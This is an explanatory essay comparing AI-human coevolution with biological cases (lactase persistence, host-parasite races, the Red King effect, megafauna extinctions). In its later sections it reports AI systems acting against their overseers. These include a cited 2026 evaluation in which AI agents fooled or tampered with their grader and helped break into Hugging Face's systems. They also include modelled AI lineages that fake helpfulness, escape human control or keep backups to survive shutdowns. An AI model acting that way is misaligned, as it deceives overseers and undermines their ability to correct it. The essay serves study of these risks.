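kV<sub>S</sub>/V<sub>G</sub>

where k is the speed of change, V<sub>G</sub> is the amount of genetic variation and V<sub>S</sub> is larger when selection is weaker. This has the same form as k/r in the lag model, with V<sub>G</sub>/V<sub>S</sub> in place of r. A population responds quickly if its members differ a lot and if being wrong costs them a lot.

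A population that lags behind also produces fewer offspring, and the loss grows roughly with the square of the speed of change. If the birds have twice as much change to follow each year, they lose about four times as many offspring. Chevin, Lande and Mace (2010), in *Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment*, use a model of this kind to find the critical rate of change, beyond which a population must shrink and die out. A shrinking population loses genetic variation, so it adapts even more slowly. According to Kopp and Matuszewski, it gets no chance to recover, because the conditions it must adapt to keep changing.

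Kopp and Matuszewski put the fastest sustainable evolutionary change at only around 0.1 standard deviations per generation or less, which for human height would be about seven millimetres a generation. *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change* reports a median rate of 0.056 standard deviations, and that populations survive for far fewer generations when the environment changes faster. Some real populations may be near the limit. Great tits in the Netherlands need to lay their eggs in time for the spring peak in caterpillars, and in one application of Bürger and Lynch's model, even mild climate change would push them close to the limit.

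A population can survive a lag smaller than the critical lag, the point at which it only just replaces itself. *Adaptive responses of animals to climate change are most likely insufficient* therefore compares the actual lag of wild populations with the critical lag. The same distinction should apply to people and AI, so evidence that the law is behind AI does not show that it is dangerously behind.

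In these models, weak selection can be more dangerous than strong selection when the environment keeps changing, at least if the amount of genetic variation stays the same. When being slightly poorly adapted does little harm, a population falls far behind the changing environment before it responds. Societies may react to AI in the same way if its early harms are mild and spread thinly over many people.

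People may go through a similar downward spiral. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to invest less in human skills once they think AI will soon take over a task. For example, a student who expects machines to do all translation by 2030 has little reason to spend four years learning Japanese. People would then lose some of their capacity to adapt just as they needed more of it. In the lag model, this means that r falls as the gap grows.

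However, the birds' struggles do not affect when spring arrives. These models of a population chasing a moving target assume that influence runs only one way, so they describe adaptation to an environment rather than coevolution. They show how a slow party can fail when the fast one does not respond to it, but they do not show whether AI would respond to people.

### How well does the argument hold up?

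In the bird models, the actual and best laying dates are both measured in days, but there is no such unit for people's adaptation to AI. Critics attacked Ogburn's idea of "cultural lag" on similar grounds. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* argues that the idea let social scientists take sides on social issues while appearing to measure them objectively. When Ogburn decided that America had needed compensation laws by 1870, he was partly judging what employers owed their workers.

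The lack of a common scale also makes it risky to put figures for AI's growth into the lag model. The x in the model is what AI demands of people, which may grow much more slowly than computing power or the number of AI systems. A tenfold increase in computing power might force a court to rewrite its rules of evidence or leave the court's work unchanged. So nobody can say whether people now hold 91% or 13%. But the numbered argument doesn't need a common scale, because it compares times. Researchers can date when a harm began, when people noticed it and when they responded effectively.

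A more hopeful objection is that r can rise. Much of the time an institution takes to act is spent waiting, and a bill may sit for a year before an afternoon's debate. People can also automate some of their defences. Software filters now stop much of the spam that people once had to recognise themselves. Vinge, though alarmed, proposed using computers to amplify human intelligence, and thought this might be an easier route to superhuman ability than AI alone. He also noticed that radical ideas seemed to enter the general culture in about 18 months, when they had once taken decades, though he acknowledged that he might just be losing his imagination.

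Similarly, individual animals can adjust their behaviour within their own lifetimes, which allows a population to survive faster change. Genetic variation can also increase once the environment starts to change, up to fourfold in large populations, though Kopp and Matuszewski caution that the increase may come too late.

To hold 91% while x doubled every six months, people would need an r of about 14 instead of 0.2. Their typical delay would have to shrink from five years to less than four weeks. A parliament or a school system probably could not adapt that quickly, though a spam filter could. Rapid change may even make good advice harder to use. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that decision-makers may struggle to choose between AI advisers that disagree.

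People can also act before a change arrives. Ogburn accepted that a society might adapt in advance, but thought this would take a very high degree of planning, prediction and control. Wiener similarly recommended that, if nobody can stop a machine in time, people make quite sure beforehand that the purpose built into it is the one they really want. In the lag model with r = 0.2 and x doubling every six months, people are always adapted to the AI of about 18 months ago. They could close the gap by preparing for the AI of 18 months ahead, but they would have to keep predicting three doublings correctly.

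Late responses can sometimes still work. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot began to display a moody and sometimes hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users shared their conversations and newspapers wrote about them, and Kulveit and colleagues report that this text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then take on the same character after a few lines of prompting, and commercial developers now usually modify their products to prevent this. People's reactions to one chatbot thus influenced later ones, first by accident and then on purpose. This is evidence against the fourth step of the argument, at least at the speeds of the past few years.

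Finally, a widening gap need not end coevolution if the faster party responds to the slower one. A chess program that calculates millions of positions a second still has to wait for its opponent to move. The lag model leaves this out because x grows in the same way whatever z does. If instead AI's demands can grow only in proportion to how far people have adapted, perhaps because new systems need willing customers and official approval, then dx/dt = gz. With r = 0.2 and the same g as before, x doubles about every 19 months instead of every six, and people's adaptation reaches 31% of what AI demands instead of 13%. People adapt no more readily than before and are still well behind, but they now slow AI down.

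This is probably the most serious objection to the speed argument, but its strength depends on what the faster party responds to. A video site's recommender already responds to its viewers far faster than they respond to it, but it responds to whether they keep watching.

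## What happens in nature and history when one partner changes much faster?

Genes and culture are a good first test of the speed argument because genes have had a faster partner for as long as people have had culture. By Perreault's figures, technology changes nearly six times as fast as animal bodies over a thousand years, but over a single month both typically change by about 1%. Culture is not always faster, either. Smiths made Japanese swords in essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years, while Galapagos finches change shape from one year to the next.

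A sixfold difference is modest, but data on arrowheads and pots probably leave out the parts of culture that change fastest. One well-studied custom shows what it takes for genes to evolve in response to a cultural change.

### Genes that caught up with milk

Babies make lactase, an enzyme that breaks down lactose, the sugar in milk. Most people stop making it in childhood, and as adults they may get diarrhoea if they drink much fresh milk. Some people carry a genetic variant that keeps them making lactase for life, a trait called lactase persistence.

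Europeans used milk long before the gene variant for lactase persistence, the ability to digest milk sugar in adulthood, became common. *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe* (2022) maps 9,000 years of milk use from about 7,000 traces of fat in ancient pottery, and shows that milk was widely used from the time of the first farmers. Itan, Powell and colleagues (2009) report in *The Origins of Lactase Persistence in Europe* that the variant was very rare or absent among early farmers in central Europe. *Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele* places the variant's rise between about 3000 BC and AD 1200. By the end of that period, 72% of people in a medieval German sample had the trait, about the same as in Germany and Austria today.

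The genetic response took about 4,000 years, or roughly 150 human generations, and began thousands of years after people took up dairying. *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans* explains that adults without the variant could still live partly on milk in the meantime, because making yogurt or cheese removes much of the lactose.

Those substitutes may also have slowed genetic change, because a population evolves slowly when being poorly adapted does little harm. Scientific American's *How Humans' Ability to Digest Milk Evolved from Famine and Disease* describes a study that used more than 1,700 ancient genomes to compare the spread of the trait with milk use, population size and other factors. The article attributes the spread to famine and disease. Diarrhoea is a nuisance to a healthy adult, but it can kill someone who is already starving or ill. The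 variant therefore spread mainly in bad years, when people who lacked it died.

Human genetic adaptation to milk is an encouraging case for slow partners, but it was an easy one because a cow's milk contained about as much lactose in AD 1200 as in 3000 BC. If the custom of drinking milk had changed every century, a genetic response that needed 150 generations would have been useless.

### Hosts that survive fast microbes

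Microbes keep changing, far faster than humans do. In ideal laboratory conditions, the gut bacterium *E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes, which would allow more than 600,000 generations in one 25-year human generation. Lo and Zhao's figure for AI was 25 to 120 generations.

Speed should be decisive between hosts and parasites, because they are enemies. Suppose each host has one of two locks on its cells, and each parasite has one of two keys. If most hosts have the first lock, parasites with the matching key multiply. Hosts with the second lock then do better until the second key spreads too, and the cycle repeats endlessly. *The Red Queen and King in finite populations* (Veller, Hayward and colleagues, 2017) analyses a game of this kind and finds that faster evolution is an advantage, whether it comes from shorter generations, more mutations, a larger population or stronger selection.

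*Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) describes how species must keep evolving to survive their evolving enemies, "yet on average their fitness remains unchanged". Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run as fast as she can to stay where she is. Leigh Van Valen proposed the idea in 1973.

Slow-breeding animals survive this race partly because of sex. *Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics* credits the idea to William Hamilton, who proposed in 1980 that sexual reproduction persists because it allows faster evolution against parasites. An animal that cloned itself would pass on the same defenses it had, and parasites would have had a whole generation to adapt to them. Sex shuffles the parents' genes, so each child has a new combination. A host species that reproduces only once every 25 years therefore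 gets far more variety from each generation than it would by cloning.

The other defence works within a single lifetime. Before any infection begins, white blood cells called B cells carry billions of differently shaped receptors. When a microbe arrives, the few B cells whose receptors happen to fit it start to multiply. As they divide, their receptor genes mutate about a million times faster than genes in other cells. Cells that bind the microbe more tightly survive and divide again, while the rest die. Within weeks the body produces antibodies that fit far better than the first ones.

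B cells evolve by natural selection over hours to days, inside an animal that breeds every few decades. The microbe should therefore be compared with these cells, rather than with the whole animal as in the ratio of 600,000 to one. The system has drawbacks, since the body must keep a vast stock of cells that it will mostly never use, and children inherit very little of the immunity their parents' B cells developed. It can also fail, as it does with HIV, which mutates so quickly that antibodies against it are usually out of date by the time the body makes them. Without treatment, the infection is nearly always fatal.

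A slow partner's response also affects how fast the other one changes. *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* describes an experiment with a bacterium and a virus that infects it. In some flasks the two evolved together. In others the researchers kept replacing the bacteria with the original strain, so only the virus could evolve. The virus evolved significantly faster when the bacteria could evolve too. A virus facing a host that never changes soon runs out of improvements to make. This slowdown would do little to help the host, because by then the virus is very good at infecting it.

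### The Red King effect

When both partners benefit from a relationship, changing slowly can be an advantage. The biologists Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann showed this in 2003 and called it the Red King effect. Their example is a family of butterflies whose caterpillars feed ants a sugary fluid in return for protection from parasites. Both sides gain, but each would gain more if the other did more of the work.

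*Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games* (Gokhale and Traulsen, 2013) describes a game in which each individual is either generous or selfish and meets one member of the other species. The benefit adds 2 to each side's payoff. Producing it subtracts 1, which the partners split if both are generous.

| An individual's payoff | Partner is generous | Partner is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| If generous | 1.5 | 1 |
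| If selfish | 2 | 0 |

An individual does best by being selfish towards a generous partner but generous towards a selfish one, because two selfish partners get nothing. If a share y of the other species is generous, a generous individual gets 1 + 0.5y on average and a selfish one gets 2y. These are equal when y is two-thirds, so generosity spreads in one species as long as less than two-thirds of the other is generous, and above that point selfishness spreads.

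Suppose the ants evolve much more slowly than the caterpillars, and 30% of each species is generous at the start. Both species initially benefit from being generous, so both begin to give more, but the caterpillars change faster. Once two-thirds of the caterpillars are generous, the ants do better by being selfish. The ants have hardly changed by then, and they start to become more selfish. The caterpillars now face selfish ants and have to stay generous. The ants end up with 2 each and the caterpillars with 1.

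If 80% of each species is generous at the start, the result is the opposite. Individuals on both sides do better by being selfish, the caterpillars become selfish first, and the ants have to accept the worse deal. Evolving faster therefore helps a species when both are becoming more selfish, but hurts it when both are becoming more generous. In this game, both species start out becoming more generous far more often, which favours the slower one. If the caterpillars evolved vastly faster, the ants would get the better deal from two-thirds of all possible starting points.

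Bergstrom says in the University of Washington's *In mutually beneficial relationship slowest evolving species gains upper hand* (2002) that fast-evolving species "give in more to pressure". This resembles the old idea in bargaining that someone who cannot change their offer may force the other side to change theirs.

However, the effect depends heavily on the details of the game. Gokhale and Traulsen also studied groups of 20 in which one generous individual is enough to produce the benefit for everyone. Almost nobody then needs to be generous, and the tipping point falls from two-thirds to about 6%. From most starting points, both species evolve towards selfishness, and the faster one wins. The faster species also has the advantage in the two-player game if mutual generosity is worth less than 1 to each side instead of 1.5. *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects* (Gao,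 Li and Wang, 2015) found that rewards for cooperation, or unequal numbers of partners, can switch which side has the advantage.

Veller and colleagues also modelled chance and rare mutations, which occasionally move the two species from one arrangement to the other. After many such switches, neither where they started nor which has shorter generations affects which species does better. Short generations are the most obvious difference between AI and people, but on this model they would determine who gets the better deal only for a while.

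Frean and Abraham (2003), in *Adaptation and enslavement in endosymbiont-host associations*, got a similar result to the original model using a harsher game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. The fast-adapting species became highly cooperative, and the slow one gave little in return. The two researchers think this helps to explain why some microbes that live inside a larger host seem to gain so little from it. Rainey feared that people would end up like the mitochondrion in such a union, but if speed decided the outcome, AI would be more likely to end up in that role.

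Speed probably does not determine which partner gains more. Bergstrom said it would take much more work to learn how important the Red King effect is in nature. The game assumes that each side gets nothing if neither is generous, so they need each other equally. People could gain from being slow only if AI lineages did badly whenever people refused to be generous, and changed in people's favour as a result.

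### Animals that met human hunters

People have been the fast partner too, since hunting methods improve through culture while prey depend on genes and limited learning. In *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014) counted 177 species of large mammal (10 kg or more) that disappeared worldwide or from a whole continent between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago, and the losses were very uneven.

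| Region | Human history | Share of large-mammal species lost |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | Humans and their ancestors evolved there | At most 13% in any country |
| Europe and Asia | Earlier human species lived in most of the region | Varied widely, mostly between the other two |
| Australia and the Americas | *Homo sapiens* was the first human species to arrive | Over 30% almost everywhere, 53% in California, 78% in Uruguay |

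The biggest animals did worst. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 11 of the world's 57 species of plant-eating mammal weighing a tonne or more survived. *Collagen fingerprinting and sequence analysis provides a molecular phylogeny* reports that Australia had lost nearly 90% of its land species over 44 kg by about 46,000 years ago.

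The main rival explanation for the extinctions is climate, which swung between ice ages and warmer periods over the same time. Sandom and colleagues found that human history alone accounted for 64% of the variation in extinctions between places and climate alone for 20%. South America and sub-Saharan Africa had similar changes in climate, yet South America lost far more species. Svenning and colleagues add that earlier ice ages were just as severe and caused no comparable loss of large animals. Elephants and their relatives had lived in North America for 16 million years before they disappeared.

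The causes of extinction are less clear within single continents. Broughton and Weitzel (2018), in *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes*, linked three North American extinctions to hunting and five to climate. Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021), in *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*, reanalysed the same data and found a link only with climate. Both studies estimate ancient populations from the number of radiocarbon dates, and Pelton and colleagues objected in 2022 that no accurate estimates exist for the crucial period. For South America, *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks, new perspectives on prey-predator models* still calls the evidence inconclusive. Still, the worldwide pattern is hard to explain without people, because the losses came tens of thousands of years apart on different continents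 and usually followed human arrival.

A difference in speed is only part of the explanation, though. *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia* estimates that Australia's large animals disappeared about 13,500 years after people arrived. If a generation lasted ten years, that was 1,350 generations, about nine times as many as lactase persistence took to spread in Europe, so in theory the animals had time to evolve.

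The large animals may have been too few to adapt. An elephant usually has one calf every four or five years, so hunters can wipe out a population by killing only slightly more animals each year than it can replace. Adults of many of the largest species had probably never had to fear a predator. And as the population models predict, a shrinking population loses the genetic variation it needs to adapt.

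The hunters also had little reason to stop. Boudry pointed out that predators rarely kill off all their prey. This is partly because a predator that depends on one kind of prey starves when that prey becomes rare. People who ran short of mammoths could eat deer, fish or roots, so the mammoths' decline did little to reduce the number of hunters, and the feedback that normally protects prey was missing.

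The usual explanation for Africa's fewer extinctions is that its animals evolved alongside hunters who were clumsy at first and improved very slowly. Svenning and colleagues find this plausible but say it is unclear how the animals adapted. They mention smaller bodies and faster breeding as possibilities, because hunted animals show both today. Alternatively, Africa may have lost its most vulnerable species long before the period in the table, as it did its largest tortoises, leaving only the hardy ones to count. Disease may also have kept human numbers down there. If the early losses explain the pattern, gradual change spread the extinctions over a longer period and did less to prevent them than the table suggests.

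### Is culture's overtaking of genes a precedent for AI?

Natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to produce human brains, but people then went from stone tools to spacecraft in a tiny fraction of that time. Some AI researchers expect something similar to happen with AI, which they call a "sharp left turn". They think training could produce a system that suddenly starts gaining abilities much faster than training had been adding them, and that people would lose control of it.

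In 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope argued that human history is no evidence for such a jump. If a brain makes two small learning updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while natural selection adjusts the species' genes once. Nearly everything other animals learn is lost when they die. But if people could pass on even one ten-thousandth of what they learned, their culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as their genes.

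On this account, human progress took off when culture began to preserve what people learned. Under evolution alone, almost all of it had been lost when they died. Pope saw no loss on that scale in AI, because developers put most of their computing power into one large model rather than training billions of separate learners and then deleting them. On his view, a clever system therefore has no similar gain to make by preserving lost learning.

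Critics replied that animals already had ways to pass on what they learned. Young monkeys copy their elders, and about a tenth of the neurons in some parts of a monkey's brain respond both when it performs an action and when it sees another animal do so. Since these abilities did not produce a human-like takeoff in other animals, the critics argued, something else must have set humans apart. Symbolic language might have let the existing channel carry far more information, or culture might have acted as a second evolutionary process running across many brains. Since nobody knows which it was, the critics said, nobody can rule out an equivalent in AI. They also thought AI still wasted much of what it learned. For example, GPT-4 could learn something new from a user in one chat but forget it in the next.

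Pope answered that what other animals pass on never builds up. Each generation of monkeys starts with roughly what the last one started with, whereas people add to what they inherit. This describes the difference fairly but doesn't explain why only humans began to do this, which was the critics' main point.

The figure of 100,000 also needs careful interpretation. It counts learning steps, most of which produce no lasting improvement, and it is far higher than the factor of six that Perreault found for actual objects over a thousand years.

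The critics seem right that human history cannot rule out a jump, though it also seems to be weak evidence for one, as Pope argues. Much of this debate does not matter for coevolution, because AI could outpace people without a jump. Pope thought AI progress could become very fast if AI systems did AI research or gathered their own training data. He expected this progress to be less abrupt than the human case, which would leave people room to experiment and correct mistakes.

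### When a slow partner kept its place

How much faster one partner changes does not by itself determine whether the slower one survives. Hosts withstand microbes that are hundreds of thousands of times faster, while Australia's giant marsupials died out even though they had more than a thousand generations to respond.

Having a fast part that could deal with the threat helped the slower partner most. Hosts had the immune system, and early farmers had cheesemaking. Perreault argues more broadly that culture lets people adapt as quickly as short-lived species while still living long lives. For a society facing AI, the equivalent might be a regulator that can suspend a product within days, even if parliament needs years to pass a law. HIV shows that such a part must be fast enough for the particular threat, not just much faster than the rest of the body.

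A slow-changing partner with no fast-changing part needed its circumstances to stay constant, as milk did, or to change gradually. It also needed to stay numerous while it adapted. African animals may have met both conditions, but even surviving species suffered heavy losses. Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, studied the genomes of 139 living large mammal species, and Svenning and colleagues report that more than 90% of them had declined severely in prehistory.

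Finally, the slow partner fared better when the fast one depended on it. Culture has always needed living people to carry it, so a custom that killed all its followers would disappear with them. Being needed has sometimes saved a species but left it little control over its life. The aurochs, the wild ox of Europe and Asia, is extinct, but its domesticated descendants, cattle, number more than a billion because people want beef and milk. People decide how cattle live, which of them breed and when they die.

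## Does AI's dependence on people keep it beneficial?

Horses fared worse than cattle. Mohseni (2026) notes in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that the United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles could do their work. This counts against Samuel Butler's expectation that machines would treat people as kindly as people treat their horses.

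AI still needs people to make chips, run power stations and repair what breaks. But that need may not make AI helpful, and it may not last.

### Why needing people is not enough

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition will favour selfish AI even if nobody wants that. He calls a system selfish if it tends to spread its own information at the expense of others, whatever its intentions. Suppose one company tells its AI agents never to break the law, and a rival tells its agents only to avoid getting caught. The rival's agents have more options, so they will sometimes do better, and other companies will copy them.

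Hendrycks doubts that dependence on people will keep AI beneficial. He expects AI to cooperate with people only while they have something to offer in return. Mixed groups often make better decisions than a single expert, but he argues that people may not improve a group of much more capable AIs, just as toddlers would not improve a jury of adults. He thinks millions or billions of AI generations could pass in one human lifetime. At today's pace of one generation every three months to a year, there would be a few hundred at most.

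In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen doubted that it does. He asked why such an extreme conclusion came without a formal model, when evolutionary biology has many. He wanted a model to include the fact that, at least for now, people reproduce the AIs that please them and recommend them to others. Few employers look for ruthless assistants, and if AI systems shirked, people might stop investing in them.

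Lo and Zhao have since built a model in which people do choose which AI systems to support. It shows that Cowen's point matters, but that AI can also benefit people in general without gaining anything from doing so.

Suppose one AI lineage spends 5% of its resources on public health, which keeps more engineers well enough to run the power stations. Every lineage uses that electricity, including those that spent nothing on health. But the helpful lineage has 5% less to spend on new copies of itself, so it falls a little further behind with each generation. This happens even if all the lineages would collapse without healthy engineers. Helping can survive competition only if people give more to the lineages that help than to those that don't.

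### Help as insurance

In Lo and Zhao's model, a lineage consists of copies that each use the same fixed amount of computing power. The lineage's inherited policy sets the probability f that a copy spends an AI generation helping people. A helpful copy puts a fraction c of its resources into some service for people and the rest into making new copies, while a selfish copy uses all its resources to make new copies. In a normal generation, a selfish copy leaves m successors and a helpful one leaves m(1 − c).

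With probability p, a failure hits every copy at once, perhaps from a fault in the shared weights, an energy shortage or a coordinated shutdown. Each copy then leaves h<sub>A</sub> successors by its own means, plus another h<sub>H</sub> if people restore it. People restore a helpful copy with probability s and a selfish one with probability 1 − s, so they make no mistakes when s is 1 and choose at random when s is 0.5.

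| Average successors of one copy | Normal generation | Shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful copy | m(1 − c) | h<sub>A</sub> + s h<sub>H</sub> |
| Selfish copy | m | h<sub>A</sub> + (1 − s) h<sub>H</sub> |

Suppose m is 1.5 and h<sub>H</sub> is 1. Failures occur in 2% of generations, helping reduces a copy's growth factor by 5%, people make no mistakes and AI cannot restore itself. A wholly selfish lineage grows by 50% in each normal generation but dies out at the first failure. A wholly helpful lineage grows by 42.5% and survives failures intact. If 40% of a lineage's copies help, it grows by 47% in normal generations and loses 60% of its copies in a failure. After 100 generations with two failures, this mixed lineage is more than three times as large as the wholly helpful one.

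Helping people therefore puts the lineage at a slight disadvantage in normal times but protects it from a loss that no amount of earlier growth could make up for.

Natural selection favours the value of f that gives the fastest growth over many generations, which is the value with the highest average logarithm of growth:

p log[h<sub>A</sub> + (1 − s)h<sub>H</sub> + f r h<sub>H</sub>] + (1 − p) log[m(1 − fc)]

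Here r = 2s − 1, which is how much likelier people are to restore a helpful copy than a selfish one. Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives the favoured share of helpful behaviour:

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h<sub>A</sub>/h<sub>H</sub>)/r

If the result is below 0, the share is 0, and if it is above 1, the share is 1. The formula applies when people help AI only after failures and s is above 0.5. If s is exactly 0.5, selection favours no help at all.

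The term p/c is the value of the insurance, which is higher when failures are common and helping takes little effort. The term containing 1 − s accounts for people mistakenly restoring selfish copies, which then get the insurance without helping. The term containing h<sub>A</sub>/h<sub>H</sub> accounts for AI's ability to restore itself.

With p = 0.02, c = 0.05 and s = 1, the favoured share is 0.02/0.05, or 0.40, if AI cannot restore itself. If AI's capacity to restore itself is 0.3 times that of humans, the share falls to 0.40 − 0.98 × 0.3, or about 0.11. It reaches zero at about 0.41 times. So AI could stop helping people long before it could do without them.

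People's mistakes have a similar effect:

| People's accuracy (s) | AI cannot restore itself | AI's capacity is 0.1 of the human one | AI's capacity is 0.3 of the human one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 40% | 30% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 28% | 16% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 7% | 0% | 0% |

If accuracy is below about 78%, selection favours no help at all in this example, even from AI that depends on people completely.

These percentages are based on the assumption that each copy acts independently, which is doubtful for copies of a single model. If all copies in a lineage acted alike, the lineage could not hedge by having some help and others not. Lo and Zhao show that selection would then favour either constant help or none. With the same figures and perfect accuracy, it would favour constant help if AI's own capacity were below about 9% of human capacity, and no help above that.

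People can also reward helpful AI in normal times, with money, data or hardware. If the reward is a fraction B of what a copy normally earns, selection favours constant help whenever rB is at least c, however rare failures are. For example, if helping reduces a copy's earnings by 5%, a reward of 5% is enough with perfect accuracy, and about 8.3% is enough with accuracy of 0.8.

This result supports Cowen, and it probably matters more in practice than the insurance. AI companies already depend on customers' payments, while a failure that destroys every copy people don't restore would be extraordinary. But the payer may not be the person affected, and payers can misjudge what they are getting. Hendrycks warns that people who try to train AI by rewarding true statements end up rewarding statements they believe, which teaches AI to agree with their mistakes. In the model, mistakes like these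 lower s.

### How the incentive can disappear

In the calculations above, AI's capacity to restore itself is fixed and requires no resources. Lo and Zhao also let a lineage put resources into that capacity, for instance by adding backup computers. In the example, a copy that uses 5% of its resources to help people secures their full restoration capacity after a failure. If the same 5% would give more protection when used for backups, selection favours giving people no help at all. The lineage still puts 2% of its total resources into insurance, as it did when 40% of its copies each used 5%, but those resources no longer benefit people.

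Here helpfulness doesn't decline gradually. Backups could improve for years without affecting it, and then one further improvement could end it.

AI can also outgrow people's capacity to repair it. If the number of copies doubles while the number of repair engineers stays the same, each copy gets half as much repair on average, so h<sub>A</sub>/h<sub>H</sub> doubles. If the ratio starts at 0.1, the first doubling reduces the favoured share from 30% to 20%, and the second reduces it to less than 1%, without any new technology. This loss is permanent if AI can keep growing without people. If it can't, failures keep reducing the number of copies, and helpfulness can return.

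People may also stop checking which AI systems are helpful, because checking takes effort and even those who don't check can benefit. If one hospital spends a month testing diagnostic software and publishes its findings, other hospitals can use them without doing their own tests. In the model, when the benefits are fully shared, people who check have fewer descendants than those who don't, and eventually nobody checks. If checkers keep some of the benefit for themselves, checking can survive, but only if enough people check to influence AI.

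Lo and Zhao treat the habit of checking as something children inherit, so it disappears over human generations. In reality, people could give up checking much faster by copying one another, though institutions could also pay for checking.

Punishing selfish AI encourages real help only if the penalty is neither too small nor too large. Suppose people misjudge 10% of copies, and a copy loses 10% of its successors by helping, 15% by faking helpfulness and 20% by escaping human control. Selection then favours real help only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of the successors of copies that people judge to be selfish. With a smaller penalty, selfish copies still leave more successors than helpful ones. A larger penalty removes so many successors of misjudged helpful copies that fakers leave more successors than real helpers do.

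Some AI systems try to fool the people who judge them. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 AI agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face's production systems. The evaluation does not show that lineages spread because of such behaviour.

### When some help is too little

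The share of help that suits an AI lineage need not be enough for people. In the model, the human population has its own growth rate, helpful AI activity adds to it and selfish activity subtracts from it. Both effects get stronger as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If they can grow without limit, people need a helpful share of at least

β<sub>−</sub>/(β<sub>+</sub> + β<sub>−</sub>)

where β<sub>+</sub> is the benefit from a unit of helpful activity and β<sub>−</sub> is the harm from a unit of selfish activity. If the two are equal, at least half of AI activity must be helpful. If the harm is half the benefit, a third is enough.

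In the example where AI's own capacity was 0.3 times the human one, the favoured share was 11%, which is too low in both cases. If such an AI population can also, without human help, grow faster than the human population, the human population eventually shrinks towards zero, even though AI would still be doing some good throughout the decline.

Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of parameters to see how often the favoured share would be large enough for people. It was large enough in 2.4% of combinations when people gave help only after failures, and in 36.4% when they also gave a reward of 20%. Nobody knows what parameter ranges are realistic, so these percentages are not odds of survival, but they do suggest that rewards make a large difference.

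Complete dependence protects people in another way. In one simulation, AI could not restore itself, and people's accuracy was 0.8. The favoured share was 20%, but people needed 32%, so their numbers fell as AI spread. The remaining people could restore fewer copies of AI, so the next failures cut the AI population sharply. With less AI, the human population recovered, and the AI population recovered later. A predator with only one kind of prey faces a similar limit.

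AI's dependence on people keeps the human population from dwindling to nothing if people's capacity to restore AI vanishes as their numbers approach zero, AI's influence has a limit, and AI cannot restore itself. The population may still fall a long way, perhaps repeatedly, so this protection does not guarantee a good life.

### Where speed enters

The ratio of 25 to 120 AI generations per human generation matters because small disadvantages compound. Suppose AI companies have trained their systems to help people, but people then stop controlling which systems spread, giving no rewards and restoring copies at random after failures. If helping makes a wholly helpful lineage shrink by about 5% per AI generation relative to a wholly selfish one, then after 50 AI generations, or one human generation, its abundance relative to the selfish lineage will be about 8% of what it was at the start.

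With 25 AI generations per human generation, helpfulness would keep about 28% of its starting level, and with 120 it would keep only about 0.2%. A disadvantage too small to notice in one release cycle can nearly eliminate helpfulness within one human generation.

Selection can also be very slow, especially when people still favour helpful copies after failures. Lo and Zhao simulated AI populations that had become largely helpful under penalties and rewards, then removed those incentives. In the three settings they tried, with 50 AI generations per human generation, the average share of helpful AIs stayed at 87% or more during the first human generation. Its long-run values were 48%, 38% and 20%, but it typically took 12 to 45 human generations to come close to them.

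The slow decline gives people time, but it could also mislead them. A whole generation of people could live with mostly helpful AI and see little sign that helpfulness would eventually fall too low. In the setting where helpfulness ended at 20%, people needed at least a third.

When the human and AI populations are both growing, the outcome also depends on how quickly AI becomes helpful. More people can restore more AI copies, so human growth makes helping people more worthwhile for AI. But AI's influence on people grows too, and if it becomes strong while AI is still too selfish, the human population starts to shrink.

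Lo and Zhao ran one such setting 1,000 times, varying only the timing of failures. People prevailed in 52% of the runs, meaning that within ten human generations AI became helpful enough for the human population to keep growing. Early failures helped people by slowing AI's growth. One run that went well for people had five failures during the first human generation, compared with only one in a run that went badly, where AI grew too quickly.

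More AI generations per human generation can also help people. Lo and Zhao suppose that people can maintain skills that don't rely on AI, but that doing so takes effort and the skills help only when AI fails. If failures are too rare, people stop maintaining the skills and lose much of their power to restrain selfish AI. With more AI generations per human generation, there are more chances of a failure. In one example, with a 1% chance of failure in each AI generation, it takes at least 13 AI generations per human generation for people to maintain enough of these skills. With a 0.2% chance, it takes 64.

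### What the model leaves out

There is no record of failures like those in the model, so p is a guess, and the other parameters are also hard to estimate. The model is therefore useful for identifying which conditions matter, but not for predicting when AI will cross the thresholds.

The insurance argument also works only if people choose which systems to restore based on how those systems behaved. After an ordinary outage, engineers usually restart everything. If they did the same after a large failure, s would be close to 0.5, and a system would gain nothing by being helpful. The engineers would probably also work for the company that owns the system, and might care more about the company's revenue than about whether the system had helped the public.

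For most of their survival results, Lo and Zhao assume that AI adjusts to the favoured share at once, but in their simulations this can take hundreds of years. The 52% figure might be quite different with realistic delays. People would have longer to respond if AI started out more helpful than selection favours, but they might wait too long for help if it started out more selfish.

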